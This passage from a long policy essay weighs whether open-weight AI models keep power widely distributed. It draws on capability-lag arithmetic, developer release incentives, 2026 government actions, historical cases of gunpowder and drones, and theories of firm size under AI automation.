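| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 3-month lag | Leader's advantage with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
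| 12 months | 1.19 times | 1.41 times |
| 5.5 months | 1.46 times | 2.13 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

Suppose two holders have the same number of chips and their power is proportional to the capability of their models. If capability doubles every year and the follower takes three months to copy the leader, the leader has 54 percent of the power and the follower has 46 percent. If capability doubles every month, the same three-month lag leaves the follower with only 11 percent. The follower would have to cut its lag to about a week to keep the 54 to 46 split.

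Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) converts open models' time lag into a capability gap, using data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete. The task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would take the lead in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because followers usually slow down once they have less left to copy.

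Closed models' advantage of 1.74 in task length may not give an equal advantage in power. Mozilla finds that both open and closed models can do tasks that take less than eight hours. A tax office that uses AI to check returns may therefore lose nothing by using an open model, but a lab might find that only a closed model can run a month-long research project. The lag matters most if rivalry depends on the hardest tasks, which are likely to include AI research.

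### Why developers publish, and when they would stop

Open models stay close to the frontier only while someone keeps paying to train them and giving them away. Once a developer publishes a model, other companies are more likely to build products around it and adopt its technical standards. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* argues that governments also want open release, because it makes their country's technology easier for the rest of the world to adopt. But releasing a model gives up part of any lead in capability.

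A developer that has no lead gives up little by releasing its model openly. A company with the third-best model can't charge as much as the leader, but it can hurt the leader by giving away something almost as good. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models to handle 95 percent of companies' queries eventually, leaving perhaps 5 percent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Since the leaders pay for chips partly out of revenue, that shift would slow them down as well as help their rivals.

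Leading developers are more cautious about releasing their models. OpenAI keeps its best models closed, and the open models it released in August 2025 performed about as well as one of its smaller closed ones. An open developer that took the lead would also have reason to hold back its best models. Open release therefore helps followers stay close to the frontier more than it helps them reach it.

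A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights instead of withholding them permanently. In 2019, OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 about nine months after announcing it. Moonshot now sells access to a new model first and publishes the weights soon afterwards. It waited 11 days with Kimi K3 and 12 days with K3.1 Pro, which it unveiled on October 23 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). If Moonshot needed more revenue, it could extend the delay to six months and still call its models open.

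Money is a likely reason for developers to stop releasing models openly. The House committees found that leading Chinese developers were losing a lot of money and relied on state investment funds and subsidized computing. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It adds that closed labs may gain a technical advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which a developer can't collect from people who run the model on their own machines.

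Many large developers have also promised to restrict any model that crosses some threshold of dangerous capability, such as helping to make biological weapons. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that nobody knows whether developers would keep these promises under pressure. Governments have described restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have not decided when to use it.

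If all developers stopped publishing today, people would keep the models they had, but their lag would grow by a month every month. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, the leader's advantage over someone who relied on open models would rise from about 1.5 times to 6.6 times within a year.

### Government action in 2026

The United States encourages open models at home while limiting the chips that China can buy. In January 2026 it relaxed those limits somewhat by reviewing exports of H200-class and weaker chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Commey observes that chip controls may slow the training of China's next model but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing one it has already trained. Chinese law gives Beijing no way to recall copies from abroad.

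The US government also became more involved in the release of American models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Such delays can distort the measured lag. If every closed model comes out 30 days later, open models will seem 30 days closer to the frontier even though nobody is copying faster.

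Congress has been more worried about who supplies the open models. By September a bill to promote American ones and publicize the risks of Chinese ones was advancing, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees' report followed on November 20, after a seven-month investigation. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were using Chinese open models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The report recommends building an American alternative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

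A ban on Chinese models would change which models Americans use, but Brazil and Indonesia could still download the Chinese ones. A strong American program would give the world a second source of models near the frontier in case the first does not last. The committees write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, users outside China would have to rely on the best open model from another country. By Raschka's figures, that could be Amazon's Ergo, which would nearly double the lag. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, the leader's advantage would rise from about 1.5 times to 2.1 times.

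### When some developers withhold and others release

Commey examines whom a developer delays by keeping an AI model private. In the paper, sophisticated adversaries, such as hostile states, look for a substitute, and so does a large, scattered population of defenders. Opportunistic attackers have few ways to get a substitute and mostly wait for a public release. The developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish with safeguards, or publish with hardly any.

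If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). An immediate release would add the same amount to its chance of having the capability by then. In Commey's baseline, adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After a year of withholding, 61 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute anyway, so an immediate release adds 39 percentage points for adversaries, 50 for defenders, and nearly 100 for opportunistic attackers.

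Withholding thus delays the slower group more, but in Commey's analysis the best policy also depends on the harm from opportunists, the value of having many defenders and the fact that a release can't be taken back. With the baseline numbers, giving selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both do much better than permanent control. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards is best in 44 percent, a head start in 31 percent, control in 18 percent and nearly unrestricted release in 7 percent. These shares are not probabilities, because the inputs are illustrative. When Commey widens the input ranges, control is best in 32 percent of cases.

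The paper is about welfare, but its arithmetic also applies to the balance of power. Suppose that finding a substitute for a withheld model takes a large state six months on average and a small country two years. After one year, the large state has an 86 percent chance of having found one, and the small country has a 39 percent chance. So if every developer withholds its models, the strongest holders may stay fairly close to one another while the rest fall behind. A handful of poles could survive this, but frontier AI would no longer be widely held.

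If just one capable developer publishes a comparable model, taking four months on average, the large state's expected wait falls to 2.4 months and the small country's to 3.4. After a year, each has at least a 97 percent chance of having the capability. The other developers' choices hardly matter, because anyone can download the published model. Open access is therefore easy to preserve while several developers near the frontier publish, but becomes fragile when only one still does.

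When followers release their models openly, they move closer to one another but not necessarily to the leader, which can use the models too. Open releases would reduce the lead only if the followers' shared research produces faster progress than the leader can make alone, or if competition from free models cuts into the leader's revenue.

Commey's basic model also assumes that people can use an AI model as soon as they have it. But Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialized processors, which many small organizations don't have.

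## How widespread weapons have ended in centralized power

Firearms spread to nearly everyone who fought in Europe and Japan, yet both places ended up with far fewer independent rulers than before. Historians disagree about how much guns contributed to this, but wide access to a weapon doesn't guarantee that power stays widely held. An organization that downloads a strong model but has no processors to run it is a little like a sixteenth-century town that could buy muskets but not walls that would withstand cannon.

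### What a common weapon leaves unequal

To win a war, an army needs training, food, transport and ammunition as well as weapons, and some of the most useful equipment comes only in large, expensive units. A small town could afford muskets, but seldom a cannon foundry or a fleet. A large state can spread these fixed costs over more taxpayers. A fortress that costs a million coins would cost each person 100 coins in a city of 10,000, but only one coin in a kingdom of a million.

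Large states also have less border to defend relative to their area. Suppose four square states, each 100 kilometers on a side, need a fortress every 10 kilometers along their borders. Each builds 40, which makes 160 in all. If the four merge into one square 200 kilometers on a side, they need only 80.

### Lanchester's square law

Size can also count for more in battle once both sides have guns. In hand-to-hand fighting, each soldier mostly faces one opponent. A force of 100 that meets two groups of 50 in turn loses about 50 soldiers to the first group, and then has no advantage over the second. With guns, everyone on the larger side can fire at the smaller side at once. Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, described this with two equations, in which b and r are the strengths of a blue and a red force:

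db/dt = −cr

dr/dt = −kb

Each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If b is the number of blue soldiers, r is the number of red soldiers, and the constants k and c measure how effective each blue and each red soldier is, then kb² − cr² stays the same throughout the battle. A force's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers. If both sides' soldiers are equally effective and blue starts with more of them, blue wins with √(b² − r²) soldiers left, where b and r are the starting numbers.

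A force of 100 that fights 50 opponents is therefore left with √(10,000 − 2,500), or about 87. After fighting a second 50, it is left with √(7,500 − 2,500), or about 71. If all 100 opponents had fought together, the battle would have been even.

More rivals make the effect stronger. Under the square law, a leader with 11 units could defeat 100 rivals with one unit each, one after another, and have more than four units left, even though the rivals started with about nine times as many units in total. If the 100 rivals fought together, they would destroy the leader and lose less than one unit. Many small holders of the same weapon are therefore safe only if they can combine before the leader has defeated too many of them.

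Concentration can also help the smaller side. In another of Lanchester's examples, 1,400 soldiers would beat 1,000 in a single battle and lose 400. But if the 1,400 are divided into two armies of 700 and the 1,000 can fight them one at a time, the 1,000 would destroy the first army, lose about 300 and meet the second on even terms.

Better weapons or training can make up for smaller numbers, but a force half the size of its opponent has to be four times as good, unit for unit, to match it. An advantage that large is harder to get if both sides run the same open model.

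The law assumes that everyone can see and shoot at the enemy and that nobody runs away. Lanchester admitted that his equations couldn't account for morale or leadership. Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise between the two kinds of fighting. With that exponent, the force of 100 finishes with 44 soldiers instead of 71.

### Gunpowder in Europe

After 1400, walls that had once held out for a year could fall to cannon in hours. Italian engineers responded with low, thick earthworks faced with brick, which could absorb cannon fire but cost a fortune. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) repeats a story that Louis XIV, on hearing the price of the fortress at Besançon, asked whether its walls were made of gold. Soldiers with firearms also needed drill, so states began to employ them all year. In the eighteenth century, even a smaller English navy ship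 cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies.

Bean (1973), in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, traces the rise of larger states to changes in warfare that raised the minimum size at which a state could defend itself. Small states could have pooled their money in alliances instead. Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, argue that alliances suffered from free-riding because interior cities could leave border cities to pay for the walls, whereas a centralized state could tax them all.

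Gennaioli and Voth model two rulers who raise taxes, pay for armies and may fight over each other's revenue. Suppose one ruler has a revenue of 60 and the other 40, and war destroys a tenth of the total, leaving 90 for the winner. The richer ruler gains on average from war if its chance of winning is above 67 percent (60/90), and the poorer one if its chance is above 44 percent (40/90). Under the ratio formula from the discussion of decisiveness, when m, the decisiveness of money, is 0.5, the poorer ruler wins 45 percent of the time, so it attacks. When m is 1, the richer ruler wins 60 percent of the time and neither gains by attacking. When m is 2, the richer ruler wins 69 percent of the time and attacks. So as money becomes more decisive, the expected gain from war shifts from the poorer ruler to the richer one.

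Before the war, each ruler decides how much to spend on building a tax system, which means buying off or defeating local nobles. This is expensive in a divided country, and if money determines who wins wars, its ruler will probably lose anyway. Some of these rulers therefore give up on building one, much like the weak players in Papazyan's model.

To test this, Gennaioli and Voth collected data on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger advantage in revenue didn't help. After 1650, the richer side won more often than its opponent, up to three times as often when the gap in revenue was large. Over the whole period, the chance of victory rose from 54.5 to 62.8 percent with a one-standard-deviation increase in revenue advantage. A larger population made no consistent difference.

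The evidence that money began to matter more around 1650 is weaker than it looks. The estimate for the earlier years rests on 38 battles, compared with 215 for the later ones. The estimated effect of revenue rises from 0.45 to 0.62, but both numbers are so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance. Gennaioli and Voth don't claim to have identified a causal effect. Causation could also run the other way, because victory brought revenue. Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740 and more than doubled the taxes it yielded. In the Seven Years' War, Frederick the Great paid between a third and a half of his costs with money from occupied territories.

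Better evidence shows that states grew more unequal in tax revenue. Between 1500 and 1780, England's annual tax per person rose from 1.5 days' urban wages to 15.5, while the Ottoman Empire's fell from 1.7 to 1.5. By 1780, shortly before its neighbors finished partitioning it, Poland's revenue had fallen from half of England's to 5 percent. As the model predicts, internally divided states were more likely than cohesive ones to let taxes fall relative to wages, and this became more common after 1650.

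In *Guns and Government* (1995), Stephen Morillo, a historian of medieval warfare, doubts that guns gave rise to strong governments. The castles Edward I built in Wales were as hard to besiege as many sixteenth-century forts, yet they didn't lead to armies as large as the later ones. Swiss pikemen had learned to attack cavalry in formation without relying on guns. In his view, effective infantry depends on trust between soldiers, which usually comes from drill, and only a fairly strong government can gather and feed enough men to drill them. On this account, strong governments came first and then made good use of guns.

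Others doubt that large states had much of a military advantage before the French Revolution. A small, rich state could buy cannon and hire mercenaries as easily as a large one, and mass conscription didn't exist yet. *War Did Make States* defends the older view that war concentrated territory, using a new measure of that concentration. The two positions are partly compatible, since money could have mattered more than population and still favored large states once they learned to tax.

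Whatever the cause, Europe consolidated into fewer states but never into one. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted some 500 political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Several of these were great powers, and none could control the others. The fortresses that poor states couldn't afford probably helped protect the richer ones from conquest, because an attacker had to take the fortresses one at a time. An English soldier complained in the 1670s that there were now "20 sieges for one battell."

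Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* argues that this rivalry is why European weapons improved so much. Rulers kept fighting and spending because the prizes were valuable and their opponents had similar resources. A hegemon would have ended the contest. Several strong states coexisted for centuries, while most of the weak ones disappeared. This is a fairly good precedent for the survival of several poles, but a poor one for the hope that open models will protect small holders.

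### Gunpowder in Japan

Portuguese traders brought the arquebus, an early musket, to Japan in 1543. The country was then divided among warlords called daimyo, whose domains were in practice independent states. Japanese smiths soon made copies, which became far more common than the originals. According to MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, firearms needed much less training than bows, and daimyo who adopted them gained an advantage over those who didn't.

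Oda Nobunaga, the daimyo most closely associated with firearms, deposed the last Ashikaga shogun in 1573. At Nagashino two years later, his gunners helped break the army of the Takeda, a clan famous for its cavalry. The Takeda had guns too, but Nobunaga had more and controlled Sakai, a port where craftsmen made guns and merchants traded in gunpowder. Nobunaga's successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, finished unifying Japan in 1590. In 1603, sixty years after guns arrived, Tokugawa Ieyasu founded a shogunate that dominated the country for more than 250 years.

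Japan was unified after guns arrived, but strong government had begun to appear there before them. Morillo used Japan to test the theory that guns caused strong government because, unlike in Europe, the date when developed guns arrived is known. If the theory were right, strong government should have appeared well after that date, 1543, since guns played little part in warfare for several decades. But by 1491 the warlord Hojo Soun was keeping conquered land under his own administration and using the income to pay his troops. Before he died in 1519, he was also surveying land and building a professional army. Other warlords, or daimyo, gathered their followers in castle towns, where they could watch them, and paid them in rice or cash, which was easier to take away than land. The number of independent domains had been falling since 1477.

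In *Japan and the wars of unification*, Lorge (2012) also rejects the idea that guns drove political change. He considers them revolutionary on the battlefield, but argues that political and social development made it possible to use them effectively. Guns made it easy to turn a peasant into a soldier, but Hideyoshi, one of the unifiers, ordered peasants to hand over their weapons in 1588.

The timing is strong evidence that guns didn't begin the consolidation, but they may have sped it up. Varley cites the historian George Sansom's view that firearms did not change Japanese warfare "at once," which is compatible with a large effect later. Other historians see a military revolution in the late sixteenth century, when nearly every army adopted firearms and war became a profession. A daimyo who could already pay and drill thousands of foot soldiers gained more from guns than one who couldn't.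 If guns mattered in this way, they made existing differences in organization more important, and open AI models could do the same.

By the 1570s, Morillo writes, the major daimyo were so strong that none could hope to eliminate all the others, and the final settlement was as much a federation as a conquest. Many lords kept their domains, and some of the outlying domains helped overthrow the Tokugawa in the 1860s.

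Japan and Europe had similar weapons and similar competition between states, but Japan ended up with one dominant power and Europe with several. In China, the state of Qin had conquered its rivals and unified the country by 221 BC, without guns. Gunpowder may have helped determine how large a state had to be to survive, but whether one of the survivors came to rule the rest depended on other factors.

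### Weapons that helped the weak

Light weapons have often helped weak groups resist strong states. Insurgents with rifles and homemade bombs drove far richer armies out of Vietnam and Afghanistan, partly because they avoided the open combat that Lanchester's equations assume. In 1962 the defense analyst Seymour Deitchman adapted the equations to guerrilla war. In his version, the insurgents can see the soldiers, but the soldiers have to fire blindly into the area where the insurgents are hiding.

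Suppose 100 insurgents hide so well that each soldier hits one only a hundredth as often as in the open, and even less often as fewer insurgents remain. It would then take about 1,400 soldiers to match them, compared with 100 in an open fight.

Insurgents can make a country too difficult to occupy, but they rarely threaten the occupier's survival. The Taliban outlasted the United States in Afghanistan without becoming its rival in world politics. Their resistance still helps keep the world multipolar, because a leading power gains little from conquering places it can't hold. Within a country, however, successful insurgents often set up a central government and disarm everyone else.

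Nuclear weapons help weaker states for a different reason. They have high fixed costs, as gunpowder did. But a state with gunpowder still benefited from a second army or another line of fortresses, while a large lead in warheads gives little advantage over a state that can retaliate.

Cheap missiles fall somewhere in between. A weak force can win with them if it finds its enemy first. The naval officer Wayne Hughes found that Lanchester's equations, which treat gunfire as a steady stream, don't suit missiles that arrive in salvos. In his model, a fleet's losses are the missiles fired at it minus those it intercepts, divided by the number of hits needed to sink a ship. Suppose three small boats fire four missiles each at two large warships, each of which can intercept four missiles and sinks after two hits. Four missiles get through and both warships sink. But if the warships fire first with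 ten missiles each, and each boat can intercept only one, all three boats sink.

A country also needs enough missiles. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina had only five air-launched Exocet missiles, bought from France. They sank two British ships, but France stopped deliveries and Argentina lost the war.

### What it takes to adopt a weapon

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "adoption capacity" for the money and the ability to reorganize that a state or group needs to use a military innovation. The money needed depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Expensive innovations favor rich states, while those that require new habits can favor newcomers, because established organizations resist changing how they work.

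Aircraft carriers take a lot of money and organizational skill. Few countries have managed to run large ones, which requires thousands of trained people and years of practice, even though any navy can see what a carrier looks like. Suicide bombing takes very little money, but Horowitz found that new militant groups took it up more readily than older ones such as the Provisional IRA, which had established ways of operating.

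*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying advanced weapons has become much harder. Germany launched its first battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* in 1908, two years after the British ship. China spent heavily and stole American designs, but in Gilli and Gilli's judgment it still hadn't matched the F-22 stealth fighter, which first flew in 1997. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that much of the knowledge needed to build one exists only in the experience of teams that have done so, and blueprints leave most of it out.

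China has since put more stealth fighters into service, so the gap may not have lasted as long as they implied. But even a temporary gap can matter if the leading country uses it. Their argument also explains why a country can publish or lose a design without enabling others to build it.

### Drones and the capacity to build millions

Small drones seem to be the opposite of a stealth fighter because they use cameras, chips and batteries that civilian industry makes in huge quantities. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that the price of one Javelin antitank missile buys more than 130 small attack drones. Even if only one in ten works, that makes 13 hits. Ukraine, with the world's 57th largest economy, could afford to produce four million drones a year.

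So low prices have helped a middle-sized state hold off a much larger one. But a war that uses up thousands of drones a day favors whoever can keep making them. Davis asks what would happen if China began mass-producing drones for war. Even a country with hundreds of drone makers can depend on one supplier for parts. Ukrainian factories have relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and other components, and Beijing began restricting exports of some of these in 2023.

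Quantity matters especially when the defender can stop only a limited number of drones at once. Suppose a city's defenses can shoot down 1,000 drones a night. A group that launches 200 gets none through, while a state that launches 5,000 gets 4,000 through. The state's advantage in damage is far greater than its 25-to-1 advantage in drones.

A weak attacker can do well when defense costs much more than attack. Davis puts the price of the drones used by the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, at $2,000 to $20,000 each, while one type of American interceptor used in the Red Sea costs more than $15 million. He cites a UN estimate that the Houthis collected $180 million a month in protection fees from shipping, enough to buy at least 9,000 drones but at most 12 interceptors. The Houthis only had to make the route dangerous enough for ships to pay or stay away, which they could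 do without defeating the US Navy. But they depended on Iran for most of their drones.

Drones also make it dangerous for soldiers to gather in one place. Davis argues that troops must now stay dispersed, as in Hughes's model, until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, then gather briefly to take a position and scatter again. Lanchester's law applies only while they are gathered. Concentrated industry is still an advantage, even though troops have to disperse.

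The two armies in Ukraine have often adapted to each other's jamming and drone designs in under 12 weeks, so a large stockpile can quickly become obsolete. That helps a small producer whose engineers work closely with its soldiers. Drones still need many people to operate and repair them. If AI takes over the flying, the number of trained pilots will no longer limit how many drones a country can use at once, and factory output will matter more.

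Drones are cheap enough to let more groups and states harm and resist stronger opponents, whether or not they favor attack. But in a long war between states, their low unit cost probably favors the state with the most factories and the most secure supply of parts.

### How AI compares

Open models remove one of the costs that helped large states in the age of gunpowder. Every city had to pay for its own walls, but only the developer has to pay for training a published model. The weights can also be copied exactly, so people who download them don't need the training team's experience. Advanced chips are much more like stealth fighters, since a design is of little use without the machines and experience to manufacture it.

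AI may also reduce the skill needed to adopt it. Unlike a musket, a model can explain how to install it, write the software around it and do some of the work of a missing expert. Organizations still have to give it access to their records and systems, decide what it may do alone and change how their staff work. New companies and small states might do this faster than a large ministry. But the daimyo who gained most from guns had spent decades building governments that could use them.

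AI resembles drones more than nuclear weapons in how much quantity matters. A holder with more chips can run more copies and assign them all to one task within minutes, without having to move or feed an army. Extra copies help more when each could run a different influence campaign or control a different group of drones than when they all search the same program for flaws, since they will mostly find the same ones. They might also add less in research if they have to wait for slow experiments.

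Small holders of AI can hide more easily than large ones. A computer running a modest model is about as hard to find as a rifle, so it could help a resistance movement or a small state make occupation difficult. A holder that relies on huge data centers can't hide them for long and has to be able to defend them, which adds another fixed cost that a free model doesn't reduce.

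## Whether AI removes the limits on the size of firms and states

Large organizations can spread the cost of a data center over more people, but they are hard to run. Managers misunderstand one another, hide bad news and put their own departments first. These failings help keep power divided among many organizations, because they stop successful firms, and to some extent states, from growing indefinitely. If AI workers don't have the same failings, one organization might be able to run far more of the economy than any does now.

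### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people can buy what they need on the market. He answered that using a market is costly, because buyers have to discover prices, negotiate and write contracts. An employer avoids much of this by hiring people who agree, within limits, to follow instructions.

Ronald Coase asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" As a firm takes on more tasks, organizing each extra one gets more expensive and its managers make more mistakes. The firm stops growing when handling one more task would cost as much as buying it from outside.

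A new technology can make firms larger or smaller. Coase noted in a footnote that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of organizing work internally. Suppose a task costs a firm $8 to do itself and $10 to buy. If AI lowers these costs to $4 and $6, the firm still does the task itself, but if AI lowers them to $4 and $2, the firm buys it.

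### Workers who all want the same thing

Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that AI will remove most of the internal costs that limit a firm's size. Dai imagines a company whose workers are all AIs that try to do what the chief executive wants. None of them shirks, schemes for promotion or withholds information, so the company saves what it would have spent on monitoring and incentives. The AIs don't need to merge their goals, because copies of a single obedient model would be enough.

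Dai writes that coordination costs among humans rise faster than the number of people. If, for example, each new worker adds $100 of value but also adds 20 cents of coordination costs for every existing worker, the firm gains from hiring until it has about 500 workers. If AI cuts the 20 cents to 2 cents, the limit rises to about 5,000 workers, and if AI eliminates these costs, the limit disappears.

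Mergers can also remove waste between firms. Suppose one monopoly makes a part and another turns it into a finished product, with no costs except what the second pays for the part. Customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the product's price. If each monopoly maximizes its own profit, the part sells for $50, the product sells for $75 and customers buy 25. A merged company would charge $50, sell 50 and earn a third more than the two firms combined. Looking only at efficiency, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything.

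In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that a successful company today can't clone the people who made it successful. An automated company could copy its best engineers, or an entire team, for the price of the computing power. Copies of the chief executive could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. Patel is only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

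Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also think the obstacles to unlimited growth seem intrinsic to humans. They describe an economic model in which firms can merge or split up their capabilities. As it gets cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm, and as more markets need the same capabilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones. If that is right, firm sizes might change little for years, with no sign of the coming switch.

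### Local knowledge and central control

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason why nobody could run an economy from the center. The necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is hard to put into words. A shopkeeper may know which regular customers will want peppermint ice cream, while an executive in another city does not.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to this argument if AI can do all the thinking that people do. In their model, a headquarters and several local managers decide who should own assets such as a chain's cafés. Contracts can't cover every situation, so ownership affects how much each side gains from extra effort. If only the manager can have the local knowledge, the manager should own the café, because headquarters couldn't use the café alone and owning it gives the manager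 more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes.

AI may be able to extract that knowledge from sales records, transcripts and the behavior of skilled workers. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the café. With two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times as valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the two branches, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make extra effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

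Headquarters also has to keep track of everything. If there are N branches and it can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 branches and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow ten of them needs a λ of about 12. If AI lets it follow all 100, it needs a λ of only about 1.2. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

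However, their model doesn't allow managers to work together without headquarters, so it leaves out what could be AI's main effect in the other direction. A hundred branches need only 100 links to a center but 4,950 to connect every pair. This is a strong argument for a center when links are expensive, but a much weaker one if AI agents can maintain each link for almost nothing.

Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local operations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that if this transfer becomes easy, local ownership may become practical where it wasn't before. Open models have some of this effect, since they give a small firm expertise it would otherwise have to hire.

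### Why many organizations might survive

In his Cosmos Institute essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier expects AI to make bargaining between people extremely easy. Personal agents would find partners, negotiate terms and check that everyone kept to them. Ten thousand residents could instantly agree on the price they would accept for a factory's extra pollution. Krier argues against central planning and doesn't discuss the size of firms, but by Coase's reasoning, easier bargaining should also help small firms work together without merging. He still wants a state to enforce the contracts, so his argument applies better to companies under one legal system than to rival states.

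*Going Headless?* (2026) describes how this might affect companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Customers bought the whole package because connecting parts from different suppliers was expensive. If agents can connect the parts, customers will pay extra only for whatever remains hard to assemble. *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites some precedent in earlier research, which documented decentralization driven by information technology. But many small firms would be less independent than they looked if their agents all ran on one company's closed model.

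The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI is more likely to consist of many specialized services than of one general agent. Krier's economic reason is that running a very general model for every small task wastes money. This is a good argument against one model doing everything, but a weak one against one owner doing everything, since that owner could have thousands of specialized models. Patel expects a giant automated firm to make specialized copies of its own AI for the reason Krier gives.

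Loyal copies would still face limits on information and computation. Each would see different things, and explaining a complicated plan to a million workers takes time and computing power. An owner could avoid much of this by running each division like a separate company and stepping in only when coordination brought a clear gain. But if every division were the only supplier of its product, the owner would have nothing to compare it with and might not notice that one was wasting half its budget. Patel similarly argues that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses now provide. He expects much larger firms but doesn't think a single firm is inevitable.

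Copies can also make the same mistake at the same time, as Hadfield and Koh warn. If ten independent firms each have a 10 percent chance of overlooking a danger, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they all rely on copies that reason identically, it is 10 percent. This is a reason to distrust a giant automated firm, though many small firms using the same open model would have the same weakness.

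Dai's argument also depends on the AIs being loyal, and Hadfield and Koh stress that developers can't be sure what their agents are trying to achieve. A chief executive who doubts the loyalty of a million AI copies has to pay for monitoring, which brings back part of the limit on size. Shareholders would have a similar problem. Patel expects them to know almost nothing compared with the AI that runs their company.

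### Whether a centralized state would pull ahead

Dai thinks some countries may nationalize all their productive resources and put them under one AI, perhaps aligned with a supreme leader. Countries that refused would then lose out unless they had some other advantage.

An increase in efficiency wouldn't be enough by itself to make one country dominant. Suppose a country with 25 percent of world output centralizes and produces 20 percent more. Its share rises to less than 29 percent. To reach half of world output, it would have to triple its production while every other country's output stayed the same. Centralization threatens plurality much more if it permanently raises the growth rate, since the lead would then compound.

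Rivals with similar AI could reorganize in the same way. If they all did, the largest states might gain the most, but no state would have an advantage merely from being centralized. The danger is greater if one state has much better AI than the others, or if only one is willing to give a single system so much control. Smaller countries can get some of the benefits of scale through trade, as long as others will trade with them.

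An inefficient country also doesn't go bankrupt and disappear as a firm does. It loses influence, but its voters may prefer slower growth to living under one ruler's AI. Many Western intellectuals also wrongly expected, on theoretical grounds, that Soviet central planning would outperform markets. But Soviet planners had nothing like modern AI, so their failure is only weak evidence that a future attempt would fail.

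AI might have a larger effect on how much territory a government can hold. Emperors depended on distant governors and generals, who could keep the taxes or rebel. AI officials and soldiers that reliably obeyed the central government would remove much of that risk.

### Fixed costs and the number of AI developers

Training a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, which limits how many developers can survive. Suppose customers pay AI companies $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and keeping up with the frontier costs each company $20 billion a year. Then at most five companies can break even. If the cost of keeping up rises to $50 billion, only two can, unless the market grows.

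Open models reduce this income. If free models cut the $100 billion in the first example by half, the market could support only two frontier developers instead of five. Open release could thus increase the number of holders of capable AI while reducing the number of companies able to build the best systems. It would instead increase the number of such companies if newcomers could start from a published model and avoid much of the cost of catching up.

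Hardware is a fixed cost too. The 64 processors that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 cost the same to buy however much they are used. An organization that uses them 5 percent of the time pays for 20 times as much hardware per answer as a cloud company that uses them constantly. Renting is therefore cheaper for most small users, but it makes them dependent on the cloud company.

Another possible advantage of size comes from data. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may generate training data as they work, and that a firm could copy the resulting improvements to all its agents. The firm with the most agents would then improve fastest. Earlier research found diminishing returns to data used for prediction, but it is still uncertain whether the same will be true of AI agents.

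### Making knowledge spread

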